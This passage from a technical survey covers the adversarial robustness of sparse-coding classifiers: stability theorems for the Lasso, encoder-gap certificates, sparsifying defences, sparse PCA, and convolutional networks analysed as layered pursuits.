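The same condition keeps atoms outside S out of the code. An atom enters the Lasso code only if its inner product with the residual reaches λ in absolute value. For an atom outside S, the perturbation contributes at most ε to this inner product and the overlap with the true atoms at most λ/2. With λ = 4ε, the total is at most 3ε, which is below the threshold. This gap leaves room for a smaller penalty. In *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022) proved a more general theorem that also covers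 penalties on groups of coefficients. For the ordinary Lasso, it allows λ = 3ε and gives an ℓ∞ bound of 6ε, which again equals 1.5 × (λ + ε).

Four fifths of the 7.5ε comes from the penalty, which shrinks the coefficients even without an attack. The theorem compares the Lasso code of the perturbed input with the true code z. But a classifier trained on Lasso codes rather than on z has already been fitted to the shrunken coefficients. For that classifier, what matters is the distance between the Lasso codes of x and x + w, which can be much smaller.

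### How strict the coherence conditions are

The coherence of an overcomplete dictionary cannot be arbitrarily small. Welch (1974) proved that m unit vectors in n dimensions satisfy

μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))).

The proof uses the matrix of all inner products, DᵀD. Its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most n of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least m²/n. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The diagonal contributes m to that sum, and the m(m − 1) other entries contribute at most μ² each. Therefore m + m(m − 1)μ² ≥ m²/n, and solving for μ gives the bound.

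Elad and Aharon used 256 atoms and patches of 8 × 8 pixels for denoising. A dictionary of that size has a coherence of at least about 0.11, so the basis-pursuit theorem allows at most three atoms in the code. The dictionary with coherence 0.054 does better mainly because it is barely overcomplete, with 1.2 atoms per dimension instead of four. When the input dimension n is high and the dictionary has many more atoms than dimensions, the coherence is at least roughly 1/√n, so the permitted number of atoms in the code grows only with the square root of the input size.

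K-SVD's objective does not include coherence, so there is little reason to expect learned dictionaries to come near this floor. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.6 lowers the limit to k = 0, and the theorem then covers no non-zero code, even one that uses neither atom. The isometry constant can be much better than coherence suggests, and Sulam and colleagues note that broad classes of random matrices are known to have good constants. But a learned dictionary is not random, and nobody can compute its constant exactly at realistic sizes.

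The problem is worse for convolutional dictionaries, because shifted copies of one pattern overlap heavily. For patterns of 64 samples, the coherence is at least about 0.09 when there are many patterns. The classical theorems then allow only about six non-zeros in the entire signal, however long it is. Papyan and colleagues avoided this limit by counting non-zeros locally. Their k is the largest number of active atoms that overlap any one patch, and their ε is the length of the perturbation within the patch where it is largest. A long signal may then contain many active atoms, as long as only a few overlap any one patch.

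The theorems proved conservative in simulations with random codes and Gaussian noise. With a convolutional dictionary of coherence 0.09, the basis-pursuit theorem covers up to about four active atoms per patch, but basis pursuit kept finding the complete support up to about 20, and orthogonal matching pursuit up to about 40. These results don't show how conservative the theorems are for noise that an attacker has optimised.

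### The encoder gap

The guarantees so far assume that a true sparse code underlies the data. Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) based their analysis of classifiers on this assumption in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, but acknowledged that it does not hold in their experiments on real images, where the true model is unknown. Sulam and colleagues replaced this assumption with a condition that one can check for each input. They took the condition from *Sparsity-Based Generalization Bounds for Predictive Sparse Coding* (Mehta and Gray, 2013), which introduced it to study how well such classifiers perform on new data.

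The condition concerns how close the unused atoms are to entering the Lasso code. Let z now be the Lasso code of x. For each atom dᵢ, compute the slack

λ − |dᵢᵀ(x − Dz)|.

The slack is zero for every atom in use and zero or positive for the rest. The encoder gap τ_s is the (s + 1)-th smallest slack, so all but s atoms have a slack of at least τ_s. If the code uses k atoms and s = k, the gap is the slack of the unused atom closest to entering the code. A larger s excludes the s − k unused atoms closest to entering, and the gap is then the smallest slack among the remaining atoms.

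In the running example, with x = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the Lasso code is (0, 0, 4) and the residual is (0.6, 0.8). The inner products with the three atoms are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the slacks are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. This gives τ₁ = 0.2 and τ₂ = 0.4.

The lemma of Sulam and colleagues states that if τ_s > 2ε, then every perturbation w of length at most ε changes the Lasso code by at most

ε/√(1 − δ_s).

The proof first shows that the reconstruction moves no further than the input. Let z′ be the Lasso code of x + w and let u = z′ − z. Combining the optimality conditions for the two codes gives ‖Du‖₂² ≤ (Du)ᵀw. The right-hand side is at most ε‖Du‖₂, so ‖Du‖₂ ≤ ε. This holds for any dictionary, even if its atoms are very similar.

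The residual changes by w − Du, and both parts have length at most ε. Its inner product with any atom therefore changes by at most 2ε, so an atom whose slack exceeds 2ε cannot enter the code. (This step is cautious. The inequality for ‖Du‖₂² also implies that w − Du is no longer than ε, so a gap larger than ε would be enough.)

Both codes thus use only the same s atoms, so their difference u has at most s nonzero entries. The isometry constant then gives (1 − δ_s)‖u‖₂² ≤ ‖Du‖₂² ≤ ε², which proves the lemma.

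The proof does not refer to a true code or require x to have an exact sparse description. The reconstruction error can be large, because the lemma compares two solutions of the same optimisation problem rather than a solution with the truth. The gap depends only on x, D and λ, so anyone who has computed the code can also compute the gap and see whether it is large enough to give a useful guarantee. The earlier theorems provide no way to check whether a photograph satisfies their assumption. Using learned dictionaries, Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images.

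In the example, the lemma with s = 1 covers perturbations shorter than 0.1 and shows that the code moves no further than the input. With s = 2, it covers perturbations up to twice as long, but the code may move up to 2.2 times as far as the input. The atom d₂ actually enters the code only after the perturbation reaches a length of 1/3, so the limit of 0.1 is conservative by a factor of more than three.

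The lemma also improves on the basis-pursuit theorem for exactly sparse inputs. For k = 4, μ = 0.054 and λ = 4ε, the overlap calculation shows that the clean input has a gap of almost 3ε, which is more than the lemma requires. The Lasso codes of the clean and perturbed inputs are therefore within a Euclidean distance of 1.09ε of each other. The basis-pursuit theorem guarantees only that the perturbed code is within 15ε of the true one. Most of the difference between these bounds comes from shrinkage, which affects both Lasso codes in nearly the same way.

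A slack can never exceed λ, so the lemma never covers perturbations of length λ/2 or more. Raising λ tends to widen the gap, but it also removes detail from the code. If λ is large enough, the code is zero for x and every nearby input, which makes it stable but useless to a classifier. Raising s also widens the gap, but it makes δ_s larger. Sulam and colleagues then combined the lemma with the classifier's margin to obtain a certified radius.

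### Two nearly parallel atoms

A simple example attains the factor 1/√(1 − δ) in these bounds, so the factor is not an artefact of the proofs. Let d₁ = (0.99995, 0.01) and d₂ = (0.99995, −0.01), two unit vectors about one degree apart. Their inner product and δ₂ both equal 0.9998.

The input (0.99995, 0) lies halfway between the atoms. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit it with an error of exactly 0.01, and they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The basic bound, 2 × 0.01/√0.0002, equals this distance. As in the three-atom example, an arbitrarily small change to the input that crosses the halfway line makes a pursuit limited to one atom move the whole coefficient from one atom to the other.

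With the Lasso, the code changes rapidly but continuously instead of jumping. With λ = 0.1, both coefficients are 0.45 at the halfway point. Moving the input up by 0.009 changes them to 0.9 and 0, and moving it down by 0.009 changes them to 0 and 0.9. These two inputs are 0.018 apart, while their codes are about 1.27 apart, or 71 times as far.

The danger shows up in the encoder gap. For the input x = d₁, the Lasso uses only d₁, with a coefficient of 0.9, but the slack of d₂ is just 0.00002. The lemma with s = 1 therefore covers only perturbations shorter than 0.00001. Setting s = 2 covers larger ones, but under that bound the code can move up to 71 times as far as the input.

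The reconstruction hardly changes during this exchange of atoms, as the first step of the proof requires. A classifier that gives both atoms the same weight would not be affected. The exchange does harm when the classifier weights them differently, for instance because d₁ was more common in one class of the training data.

### Sparse algorithms that are not stable

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that a sparse learning algorithm, such as the Lasso, cannot be stable. This well-known result does not contradict the stability theorems, because it concerns a different kind of stability. The paper defines an algorithm as stable if removing one training example barely changes its loss on any possible test input, and if that change shrinks as the training set grows. A sparse algorithm is defined as one that, given two identical features, can put weight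 on one and none on the other.

Suppose two features have equal values in all 1,000 training examples. The Lasso can predict equally well with either one, and it may put all the weight on the first. Now add one example in which the first feature is 0, the second is 1, and the correct output fits the second. The best sparse solution moves all the weight to the second feature. A test input that has only the first feature then gets a completely different prediction, and the same would happen with a million training examples. Penalising the sum of squared weights avoids this because it spreads the weight across both features, but the solution is no longer sparse.

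In that setting, the Lasso learns a predictor's weights from a training set, whereas in sparse coding it computes the code of one input with a dictionary that training has already fixed. The two problems have the same form, with atoms as the features and the entries of x as the training outputs. But each training example supplies a row of the matrix as well as an output, so changing an example corresponds to changing a row of D, which an attacker who perturbs the input cannot do. The proof also depends on identical features, which correspond to identical atoms with a coherence of 1. The stability theorems exclude such atoms, so the two sets of results are compatible.

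Sulam and colleagues proved that a small change to the dictionary changes the code only slightly when the input has a large enough gap. With inputs of at most unit length, λ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, their condition can hold only if the dictionary changes by less than about 0.00002 in spectral norm, the largest factor by which the change can stretch a code. Attackers who can tamper with the training data may be able to exploit this sensitivity, but Sulam and colleagues did not bound how far one altered training example can move a learned dictionary.

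## From a stable code to a guaranteed label

A classifier that works on sparse codes has one weight per atom for each class. A class's score is the inner product of its weights with the code, so a bound on the change in the code also bounds the change in the scores. If the scores cannot change by as much as the margin, the label cannot change.

Let v_y hold the weights of the predicted class and v_j those of another class. The predicted class leads the other by (v_y − v_j)ᵀz. A perturbation that moves the code from z to z′ changes this lead by at most ‖v_y − v_j‖₂‖z′ − z‖₂. The encoder gap lemma limits the second factor: if the gap τ_s exceeds 2ε, a perturbation of length ε moves the Lasso code by at most ε/√(1 − δ_s). Let ρ be the margin and c the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. After the attack, the predicted class still leads by at least

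ρ − cε/√(1 − δ_s).

Sulam and colleagues turned this into a certified radius. No perturbation of length ε can change the label if

ε ≤ min{τ_s/2, ρ√(1 − δ_s)/c}.

The first term keeps all but s atoms out of the code, and the second keeps the change in the scores within the margin. Only the ratio ρ/c matters, so multiplying all the weights by ten does not increase the radius. Since nobody can compute δ_s for a large dictionary, Sulam and colleagues replace it with the Babel function B(s − 1). They then compute the radius for every s and keep the largest.

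### Which term sets the limit

In the running example, x = (3, 4) has the Lasso code (0, 0, 4) at λ = 1. Suppose class A has the weights (0, 0, 0.5) and class B has (0, 0.5, 0). Their scores are 2 and 0, so ρ = 2, and c is about 0.71. With s = 1, half the gap is 0.1 and the margin term is 2.83. With s = 2, half the gap is 0.2, and the margin term falls to 1.26 because d₂ and d₃ are similar. The smaller term limits the certified radius, so s = 2 is the better choice and gives a radius of 0.2, which is half the gap.

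The shortest perturbation that changes the label moves x just past (1.5, 4.5), where d₂ and d₃ fit the input equally well. Its length is about 1.58, eight times the certified radius. The certificate is conservative because it holds only while it can rule out another atom entering the code, even though an atom with a tiny coefficient hardly affects the scores. The margin term sets the radius for inputs near a decision boundary. If class A led by only 0.05c, for instance, the radius would be 0.05.

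Raising λ widens the gap but shrinks the coefficients, and the margin shrinks with them. In the example, both effects are easy to compute:

| λ | Code | Half the gap (s = 2) | Margin term (s = 2) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 4) | 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 3) | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2) | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.4 (from s = 1) |

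The radius peaks at about 0.61, near λ = 3.06, where the two terms for s = 2 are equal.

The certified radius is at most λ/2 for every choice of s, because no atom's slack exceeds λ. The code is zero once λ reaches ‖x‖₂, so any input with a non-zero code has a certified radius below ‖x‖₂/2. Accuracy suffers well before λ gets that large, because the atoms that drop out of the code may be the ones that distinguish two similar classes.

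### Tests on artificial data and handwritten digits

Sulam and colleagues first tested the certificate on artificial data, using their dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions. They drew sparse codes z with random supports, computed the inputs Dz and scaled them to unit length. They used a random weight vector to assign the labels and discarded every input with a margin below 0.05. The classifier used the same dictionary and weights, so by construction it classified every clean input correctly.

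They then ran projected gradient descent with increasing ε. The attack changed no labels for ε up to the smallest certified radius in the dataset, as the theorem requires. They describe the bound as somewhat loose. Some of the apparent looseness may come from the attack, since projected gradient descent can miss the shortest harmful perturbation. In a second artificial dataset, the classes overlapped, so the classifier made mistakes even without an attack. For this dataset, they chose a target margin that corresponded to 75% accuracy on validation data. The radius computed from that margin guarantees at least 75% accuracy under any smaller perturbation.

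These conditions are about as favourable as they can be, because the data really are sparse and the atoms barely overlap. Sulam and colleagues also ran a test on real images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in ten classes. They trained a dictionary of 256 atoms together with the class weights. Their objective added two penalties to the classification loss. One was on inner products between different atoms, which K-SVD's objective does not penalise, and the other was on large class weights, which make c large. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so this dictionary is not overcomplete. Its atoms could therefore in principle all be perpendicular, and Welch's lower limit on coherence does not apply.

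During training, they approximated each code with 25 iterations of a faster version of iterative soft thresholding, which they could differentiate through. For the certificate they needed the exact code, because the gap depends on conditions that only an exact Lasso solution meets. So they used the iterations to find the support and then solved for the coefficients directly.

They trained one model with λ = 0.2 and one with λ = 0.3, and measured certified accuracy on 200 test images. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. They compared both models with randomized smoothing, which can certify any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no perturbation below a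 computable ℓ2 length can change the outcome. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy.

The two methods gave comparable certified accuracy. The model with λ = 0.3 reached larger radii than the one with λ = 0.2 (their upper limits were 0.15 and 0.1, respectively), but the larger penalty made its code less expressive. With only 200 images, an accuracy of around 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

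The sparse-coding certificate has practical advantages over randomized smoothing. It is deterministic and needs only one code per image, and one model provides certificates at all radii. Smoothing needs many evaluations per image and a different smoothed model for each noise level. Its guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, which Sulam and colleagues set at 0.01%. But smoothing works with any classifier, including deep networks far more accurate than a linear classifier on sparse codes.

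### From training images to new ones

A certificate applies to one input at a time. Sulam and colleagues also bounded the difference between the average loss under attack on the training data and the expected loss under attack on new data. This bound requires every training input to have a gap greater than 2ε, so a single image with a small gap lowers the largest ε the bound can cover.

For n input dimensions, m atoms and N training examples, the main term of the bound scales as √((n + 1)m/N), up to logarithmic factors. The perturbation size ε appears in a smaller term, proportional to (1 + ε)²/N. On this analysis, a classifier needs only slightly more data to generalise under attack than to generalise on clean inputs.

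There is also a minimum number of examples, inversely proportional to (τ − 2ε)², where τ is the smallest gap in the data. With λ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, this minimum is up to about 29,000 examples when the smallest gap is 0.15, and up to about 720,000 when it is 0.11.

The bound is vacuous for the MNIST model because its main term exceeds the largest possible loss. The product (n + 1)m is about 200,000, while the dataset has 60,000 training images. With the logarithm included, the main term would fall below the largest possible loss only with more than three million images. The bound still identifies quantities that matter, such as the gap and the overlap between atoms, but the evidence that this classifier works on new digits comes from the test set. Sulam and colleagues found that training produced large gaps in their experiments, but the theorem does not explain why, and they left the question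 open.

### Attacks that change every pixel

All these guarantees are for the ℓ2 norm. If each of 784 pixels changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is 28 times that amount. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.1 therefore covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to about 0.0036.

For a linear classifier that works directly on pixels, one can calculate the effect of an ℓ∞ attack exactly. Let the score be vᵀx, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. The score then rises by

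ε(|v₁| + … + |v_n|) = ε‖v‖₁.

This is why the ℓ1 norm is called the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so an ℓ2 attacker changes the score by at most ε‖v‖₂.

Sparsity limits the ℓ∞ attacker's effect, which is proportional to the ℓ1 norm of the weights, but not the ℓ2 attacker's. A weight vector of unit length with k non-zero entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √k, reached when those entries have equal magnitude. With 784 equal weights, the ℓ∞ attacker's effect is 28ε, and with 16 it is 4ε. The ℓ2 attacker's effect is ε in both cases.

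Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, obtained a similar reduction by placing a sparsifying step in front of the classifier instead of making its weights sparse. The step expresses the image in an orthonormal basis of n wavelets, keeps the k largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the image. If the attack does not change which coefficients are kept, the step projects the perturbation onto the k active wavelets. The effective weights on the perturbation are then Pv instead of v, where P is that projection, and the largest possible effect is ε‖Pv‖₁.

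As in the denoising calculation, the projection shortens v to about √(k/n) of its length if v has no particular relation to the active wavelets. If each wavelet covers only a few pixels, Pv is also non-zero at only a small multiple of k pixels, which lowers its ℓ1 norm further. Together the two effects reduce the attacker's influence to roughly k/n of what it was. With atoms that spread over the whole image, such as cosine waves, only the first effect applies, so the influence falls to about √(k/n). When k/n is 2%, about 2% of the attacker's influence remains with the small wavelets and about 14% with the cosine waves.

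Marzi and colleagues proved results of this kind for random weights. If the attacker ignores the sparsifying step, the remaining influence is about k/n. If the attacker takes that step into account, the remaining influence is k/n times a factor that grows only with powers of log n, provided that the wavelets are localised. Both results require a stable support. Their theorem ensures this if the smallest retained coefficient exceeds 2Mε, where M is the largest ℓ1 norm among the wavelets.

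Their experiments used a linear classifier to separate the MNIST digits 3 and 7. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the attack could change each by 0.25, an eighth of the range. The sparsifying step kept 2% of the coefficients, and they retrained the classifier on the sparsified images.

| Attack | No sparsifying step | With sparsifying step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attacker ignores the step | 0% | 97.31% |
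| Attacker accounts for the step | 0% | 94.62% |

The last figure shows a large gain, but it is not a certified accuracy. The attacker in that row maximises ε‖Pv‖₁ assuming that the support stays fixed, and Marzi and colleagues report that the condition for a fixed support holds only approximately. A stronger attacker could try to change the support as well.

Marzi and colleagues' own results show that the fixed-support attack was not the strongest available. When the sparsifying step kept more coefficients, this attack did less damage than the one that ignored the step. The researchers acknowledge that iterative attacks would do better in this setting, but they did not test them because they considered the setting of no practical interest. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) continued this line of work with neural networks.

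### Sparse principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces an image to a few numbers by projecting it onto the perpendicular directions in which the training data vary most. Each direction usually has a non-zero weight on nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA looks for directions that use only a few pixels each. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, September 2025) compared the two as the first stage of a classifier.

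If a linear classifier with weights u follows the projection matrix A, the score is uᵀAx plus a constant, and the effective pixel weights are Aᵀu. For two classes, with the margin measured as the distance of the score from zero, the certified radii are

margin/‖Aᵀu‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks and margin/‖Aᵀu‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks.

These radii are exact, because a slightly larger perturbation in the worst direction changes the label. For several classes, the same calculation applies to the difference between the weights of each pair of classes. The sparsity here is in the weights rather than the activations.

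Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse components enlarge both radii by shrinking these norms. For ℓ∞ attacks, this is plausible but not guaranteed. Each of their MNIST components kept about 5% of its weights, or 39 pixels, so the ℓ1 norm of one component is at most about 6.2, compared with up to 28 for a dense one. But the classifier combines 100 to 200 components with thousands of non-zero weights in total, so the combined vector Aᵀu may be dense.

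For ℓ2 attacks, the argument is even weaker. Ordinary PCA uses perpendicular directions of unit length, so its matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 1. The sparse directions in this formulation also have unit length, and any matrix with a unit-length row has a spectral norm of at least 1. Sparse PCA can therefore at best match ordinary PCA on this measure.

Steunou and colleagues also tested both projections experimentally, following each with a small non-linear network with two hidden layers, which the exact certificates do not cover. Clean accuracy was nearly the same with sparse PCA as with ordinary PCA. Under a one-step ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At size 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse PCA and near chance with ordinary PCA. The difference was even larger under iterative attacks, including projected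 gradient descent with 40 steps.

The same pattern appeared in a two-class task, telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Sparse PCA had only a slight advantage against an attack that used just the model's outputs, with 5,000 queries per image. Under ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the two methods performed similarly for small perturbations and diverged as the perturbations grew. These attacks were comparatively weak, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.2, whereas an ℓ∞ perturbation that changes all 784 pixels by 0.2 has an ℓ2 length of 5.6.

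White-box attacks can easily follow gradients through a linear projection and a small network, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation here than for a defence with discontinuous steps. The comparison does show that sparse PCA has an advantage over ordinary PCA. Steunou and colleagues leave to future work whether sparse PCA would also add anything to adversarial training.

### Certificates for networks with inactive units

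Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extended the sparse-coding certificate to non-linear networks. They consider any representation in which, for perturbations up to some local radius, a chosen set of inactive units stays inactive and the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The label then stays the same for perturbations up to the smaller of the local radius and a term proportional to the margin divided by that multiple. For the Lasso, the local radius is half the encoder gap and the multiple is 1/√(1 − δ_s), which recovers the earlier certificate up to a constant in the margin term.

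Most feedforward networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If an inactive unit's result is the negative number −a and its weight vector has length b, no perturbation of the layer's input shorter than a/b can switch the unit on. This distance has the same function as an atom's slack in the Lasso.

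Suppose a layer has three units with unit-length weight vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), and their sums for a given input are 1.2, −0.05 and −0.9. If the certificate relies on both inactive units staying off, only the first row of weights is needed to bound the layer's effect, and the layer multiplies the length of a perturbation by at most 1. This bound holds only for perturbations up to length 0.05. If the certificate allows the second unit to switch on, the local radius rises to 0.9 and the bound to about 1.26. With no unit assumed inactive, the bound for the whole matrix is about 1.61. As with the choice of s for the encoder gap, allowing a few more units to be active can make the radius much larger.

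In a deep network, the multiples of successive layers are multiplied together, and each layer's local radius must be divided by the product of the multiples before it. The number of possible choices grows exponentially with depth. Muthukumar and Sulam avoid trying them all by proposing a radius, going through the layers once to find which units are certain to stay off, and checking the result against the margin. A binary search over proposed radii then finds the best certificate of this kind.

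Within the local radius, the network behaves exactly like a smaller one without the stable inactive units. This smaller network is still non-linear because its remaining units may switch on or off. Muthukumar and Sulam report that in typical settings this approach lowers the bound on the network's sensitivity by a factor of two to three, compared with a bound that holds for all inputs. The bound still multiplies across layers, which can make the certificate very small in a deep network. They also proved a generalisation bound for attacked networks, but acknowledge that it is uninformative when a network has far more parameters than training examples, as most modern networks do.

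They tested fully connected networks on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. They left convolution and pooling, which larger image tasks require, to later work. Since 2019, researchers have used randomized smoothing to certify classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels in colour has 150,528 values, almost 200 times as many as an MNIST digit.

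Sparse coding is hard to bring to that scale partly for mathematical reasons. Sulam and colleagues note that their certificate holds for convolutional dictionaries, but that its limits on coherence may become prohibitive for them. They suggest defining the encoder gap locally, the way Papyan and colleagues counted active atoms patch by patch.

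## The forward pass of a network as a layered sparse-coding algorithm

Convolutional dictionaries, which have difficulty meeting the coherence conditions of the stability theorems, are closely related to the convolutional networks that classify images. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016) showed that the forward pass of such a network, the computation that turns an input into an output, has the same form as a simple pursuit repeated layer by layer. Theorems about pursuits may therefore apply to ordinary networks, and a better pursuit may make a network more robust.

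### Codes that have codes of their own

In the multi-layer model, the input has a sparse code z₁ over a dictionary D₁, z₁ has a sparse code z₂ over a second dictionary D₂, and so on:

x = D₁z₁, z₁ = D₂z₂, z₂ = D₃z₃, …

Each dictionary is convolutional, and k is again the largest number of active atoms that overlap any one patch. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = D₁D₂z₂. Each column of D₁D₂ is a combination of first-layer atoms, and Papyan and colleagues call these columns molecules. For example, if the atoms of D₁ were short edges, a molecule might be a corner made of two edges.

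The model is restrictive because z₁ must be sparse and also equal D₂z₂. If each second-layer atom has 50 non-zero entries and z₂ uses four atoms, z₁ can have up to 200 non-zero entries. The second-layer atoms must therefore be sparse too, unless many entries cancel. Papyan and colleagues proved that when the model holds and k is below ½(1 + 1/μ) in every layer, no other set of codes is as sparse.

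### A convolution, a bias and a ReLU

A convolutional layer with filters W and biases b computes ReLU(Wᵀx + b). Its three operations match those of a pursuit:

1. The convolution computes the inner product of the input with every filter at every position. If the filters are the atoms of a dictionary, the result is Dᵀx.
2. The bias adds a constant to each inner product. If the constant is −λ, the result is Dᵀx − λ.
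3. The ReLU replaces negative values by zero, which gives max(Dᵀx − λ, 0).

The last expression is soft thresholding for codes restricted to nonnegative coefficients. The first iteration of iterative soft thresholding computes the same expression when it starts from z = 0 with L = 1. An ordinary layer performs this one iteration and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with its own dictionary. Papyan and colleagues call this procedure layered thresholding.

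The running example shows how crude a single pass is. For x = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the inner products are 3, 4 and 5, so the layer returns (2, 3, 4), whereas the Lasso code is (0, 0, 4). Further passes would subtract d₃'s contribution from x before updating the other two coefficients, but a single pass computes each coefficient as if its atom were the only one. The resulting code describes the input poorly, because it reconstructs x as (4.4, 6.2).

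Networks do not match pursuits exactly. A network can learn a positive bias, which does not correspond to any sparsity penalty. Papyan and colleagues also left out pooling, the step that shrinks a layer's output by summarising neighbouring values. Ruling out negative coefficients does not, in principle, limit what a dictionary can represent, since one can add −d to it for every atom d. But the enlarged dictionary has a coherence of 1, and the stability theorems do not cover it. Papyan and colleagues instead proved their theorems for soft thresholding that keeps both positive and negative coefficients. Under the conditions of those theorems, this version and the nonnegative one give the same output if the true codes have no negative coefficients.

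Any ReLU network with negative biases can be read as layered thresholding, because the match depends only on the computation. Photographs need not have sparse codes over the network's filters, and training for classification does not specifically favor filters that can reconstruct the images.

### Running the pursuit to the end

If one pass is a crude pursuit, an obvious improvement is to run more. Layered basis pursuit, which Papyan and colleagues also proposed, solves a Lasso problem in each layer:

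minimise ½‖zᵢ₋₁ − Dᵢzᵢ‖₂² + λᵢ‖zᵢ‖₁, where z₀ is the input x.

In practice, researchers unroll the iterations by writing a fixed number of passes as successive steps of one network, then train through all of them. Every pass in a layer uses the same dictionary and penalty, so the unrolled network has the same number of parameters as the ordinary one. Its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

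Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, had already turned unrolled passes into a trainable network called LISTA (learned iterative soft thresholding algorithm). Each pass can be written as z ← S(Ax + Gz), with A = Dᵀ/L and G = I − DᵀD/L. LISTA treats A, G and the thresholds as free parameters and trains them so that a few passes come close to the exact sparse code. This saves time, but the stability theorems apply to exact Lasso codes and don't guarantee that a learned approximation is equally stable under attack.

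### Conditions for a correct label

Romano and colleagues added a linear classifier to the last layer's code and studied when an attack cannot change its label. For an ideal pursuit with one layer, the basic stability bound implies that an attack cannot change the label if the margin exceeds 2cε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ), where c is again the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. Adding classes can only increase c, which fits the observation that classifiers with many classes are easier to fool.

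For thresholding, the condition follows from a short calculation. Take a fully connected layer, whose true code has k non-zeros with absolute values between z_min and z_max. For an active atom, the inner product with the perturbed input differs from the true coefficient by at most (k − 1)μz_max + ε, because the other active atoms and the perturbation both interfere. For an inactive atom, the inner product is at most kμz_max + ε in absolute value. A threshold can separate the active atoms from the inactive ones if

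z_min − (k − 1)μz_max − ε > kμz_max + ε,

which is the same as

k < ½(1 + z_min/(μz_max)) − ε/(μz_max).

Romano and colleagues require this in every layer. The ratio z_min/z_max matters because a large coefficient can raise the inner product of an inactive atom above that of an active atom with a small coefficient. Basis pursuit avoids this by subtracting what the large coefficient explains. Its condition is k ≤ ⅓(1 + 1/μ), whatever the ratio. For a coherence of 0.054 and a negligible perturbation, the largest permitted k is as follows:

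| z_min/z_max | Thresholding | Basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 6 |

Romano and colleagues call the condition for basis pursuit the less strict one. This is true when the smallest coefficient is less than about two thirds of the largest, which is surely the usual case.

Thresholding also leaves an error even without an attack. Each coefficient can be wrong by up to ε + (k − 1)μz_max + λ, and only ε comes from the perturbation. Hard thresholding, which sets small values to zero without shrinking the others, would remove λ. Papyan and colleagues suggest that networks use the ReLU anyway because a function with jumps would make training harder.

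Each layer's error becomes the next layer's perturbation, which can make the conditions of the theorem for thresholding impossible to satisfy. Suppose two fully connected layers each have a coherence of 0.054 and codes with four non-zeros. Even for ε = 0, the permitted error of the first layer is so large that the coefficients of z₂ would have to be at least 2.4 times the largest coefficient of z₁. But D₂z₂ would then be longer than z₁ can be, so no input satisfies the conditions. For any input to satisfy them, the coherence would have to be below about 0.03.

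### How the error bound grows with depth

For layered basis pursuit, the theorem of Romano and colleagues sets the penalty in each layer to four times the error bound of the layer before. Each layer then multiplies the bound by 7.5√p, where p is the largest number of non-zeros in any patch of its code. The label is safe if the margin exceeds the classifier's weight norm times the error bound of the last code. (The printed condition counts the last layer's factor twice, which makes it stricter than it needs to be.)

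With four non-zeros per patch, the factor is 15 for each layer and 15³ = 3,375 for three layers. The prescribed penalty in the third layer is 900ε. If the input and its codes have lengths of about 1, this penalty sets the third code to zero once ε reaches about 0.001. The guarantee for a three-layer network therefore covers only very small perturbations.

An ideal pursuit would do better, but Papyan and colleagues showed that its error still grows by a factor of 2/√(1 − (2k − 1)μ) per layer. For k = 4 and μ = 0.054, that is a factor of about 2.5 per layer, or about 16 over three layers. They doubted that even this growth reflects how deep networks behave, and suggested that random noise might spread more slowly than adversarial noise.

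Most of the factor of 3,375 comes from the shrinkage of the coefficients, as in the single-layer theorem, rather than from sensitivity to an attack. If the attack changes no layer's support, the outputs for x and x + w differ much less. In fully connected layers with the same k and μ, a thresholding layer multiplies the perturbation by at most √(1 + 3μ), or 1.08, and a Lasso layer by at most 1.09. After three layers, these bounds are about 1.25 and 1.30.

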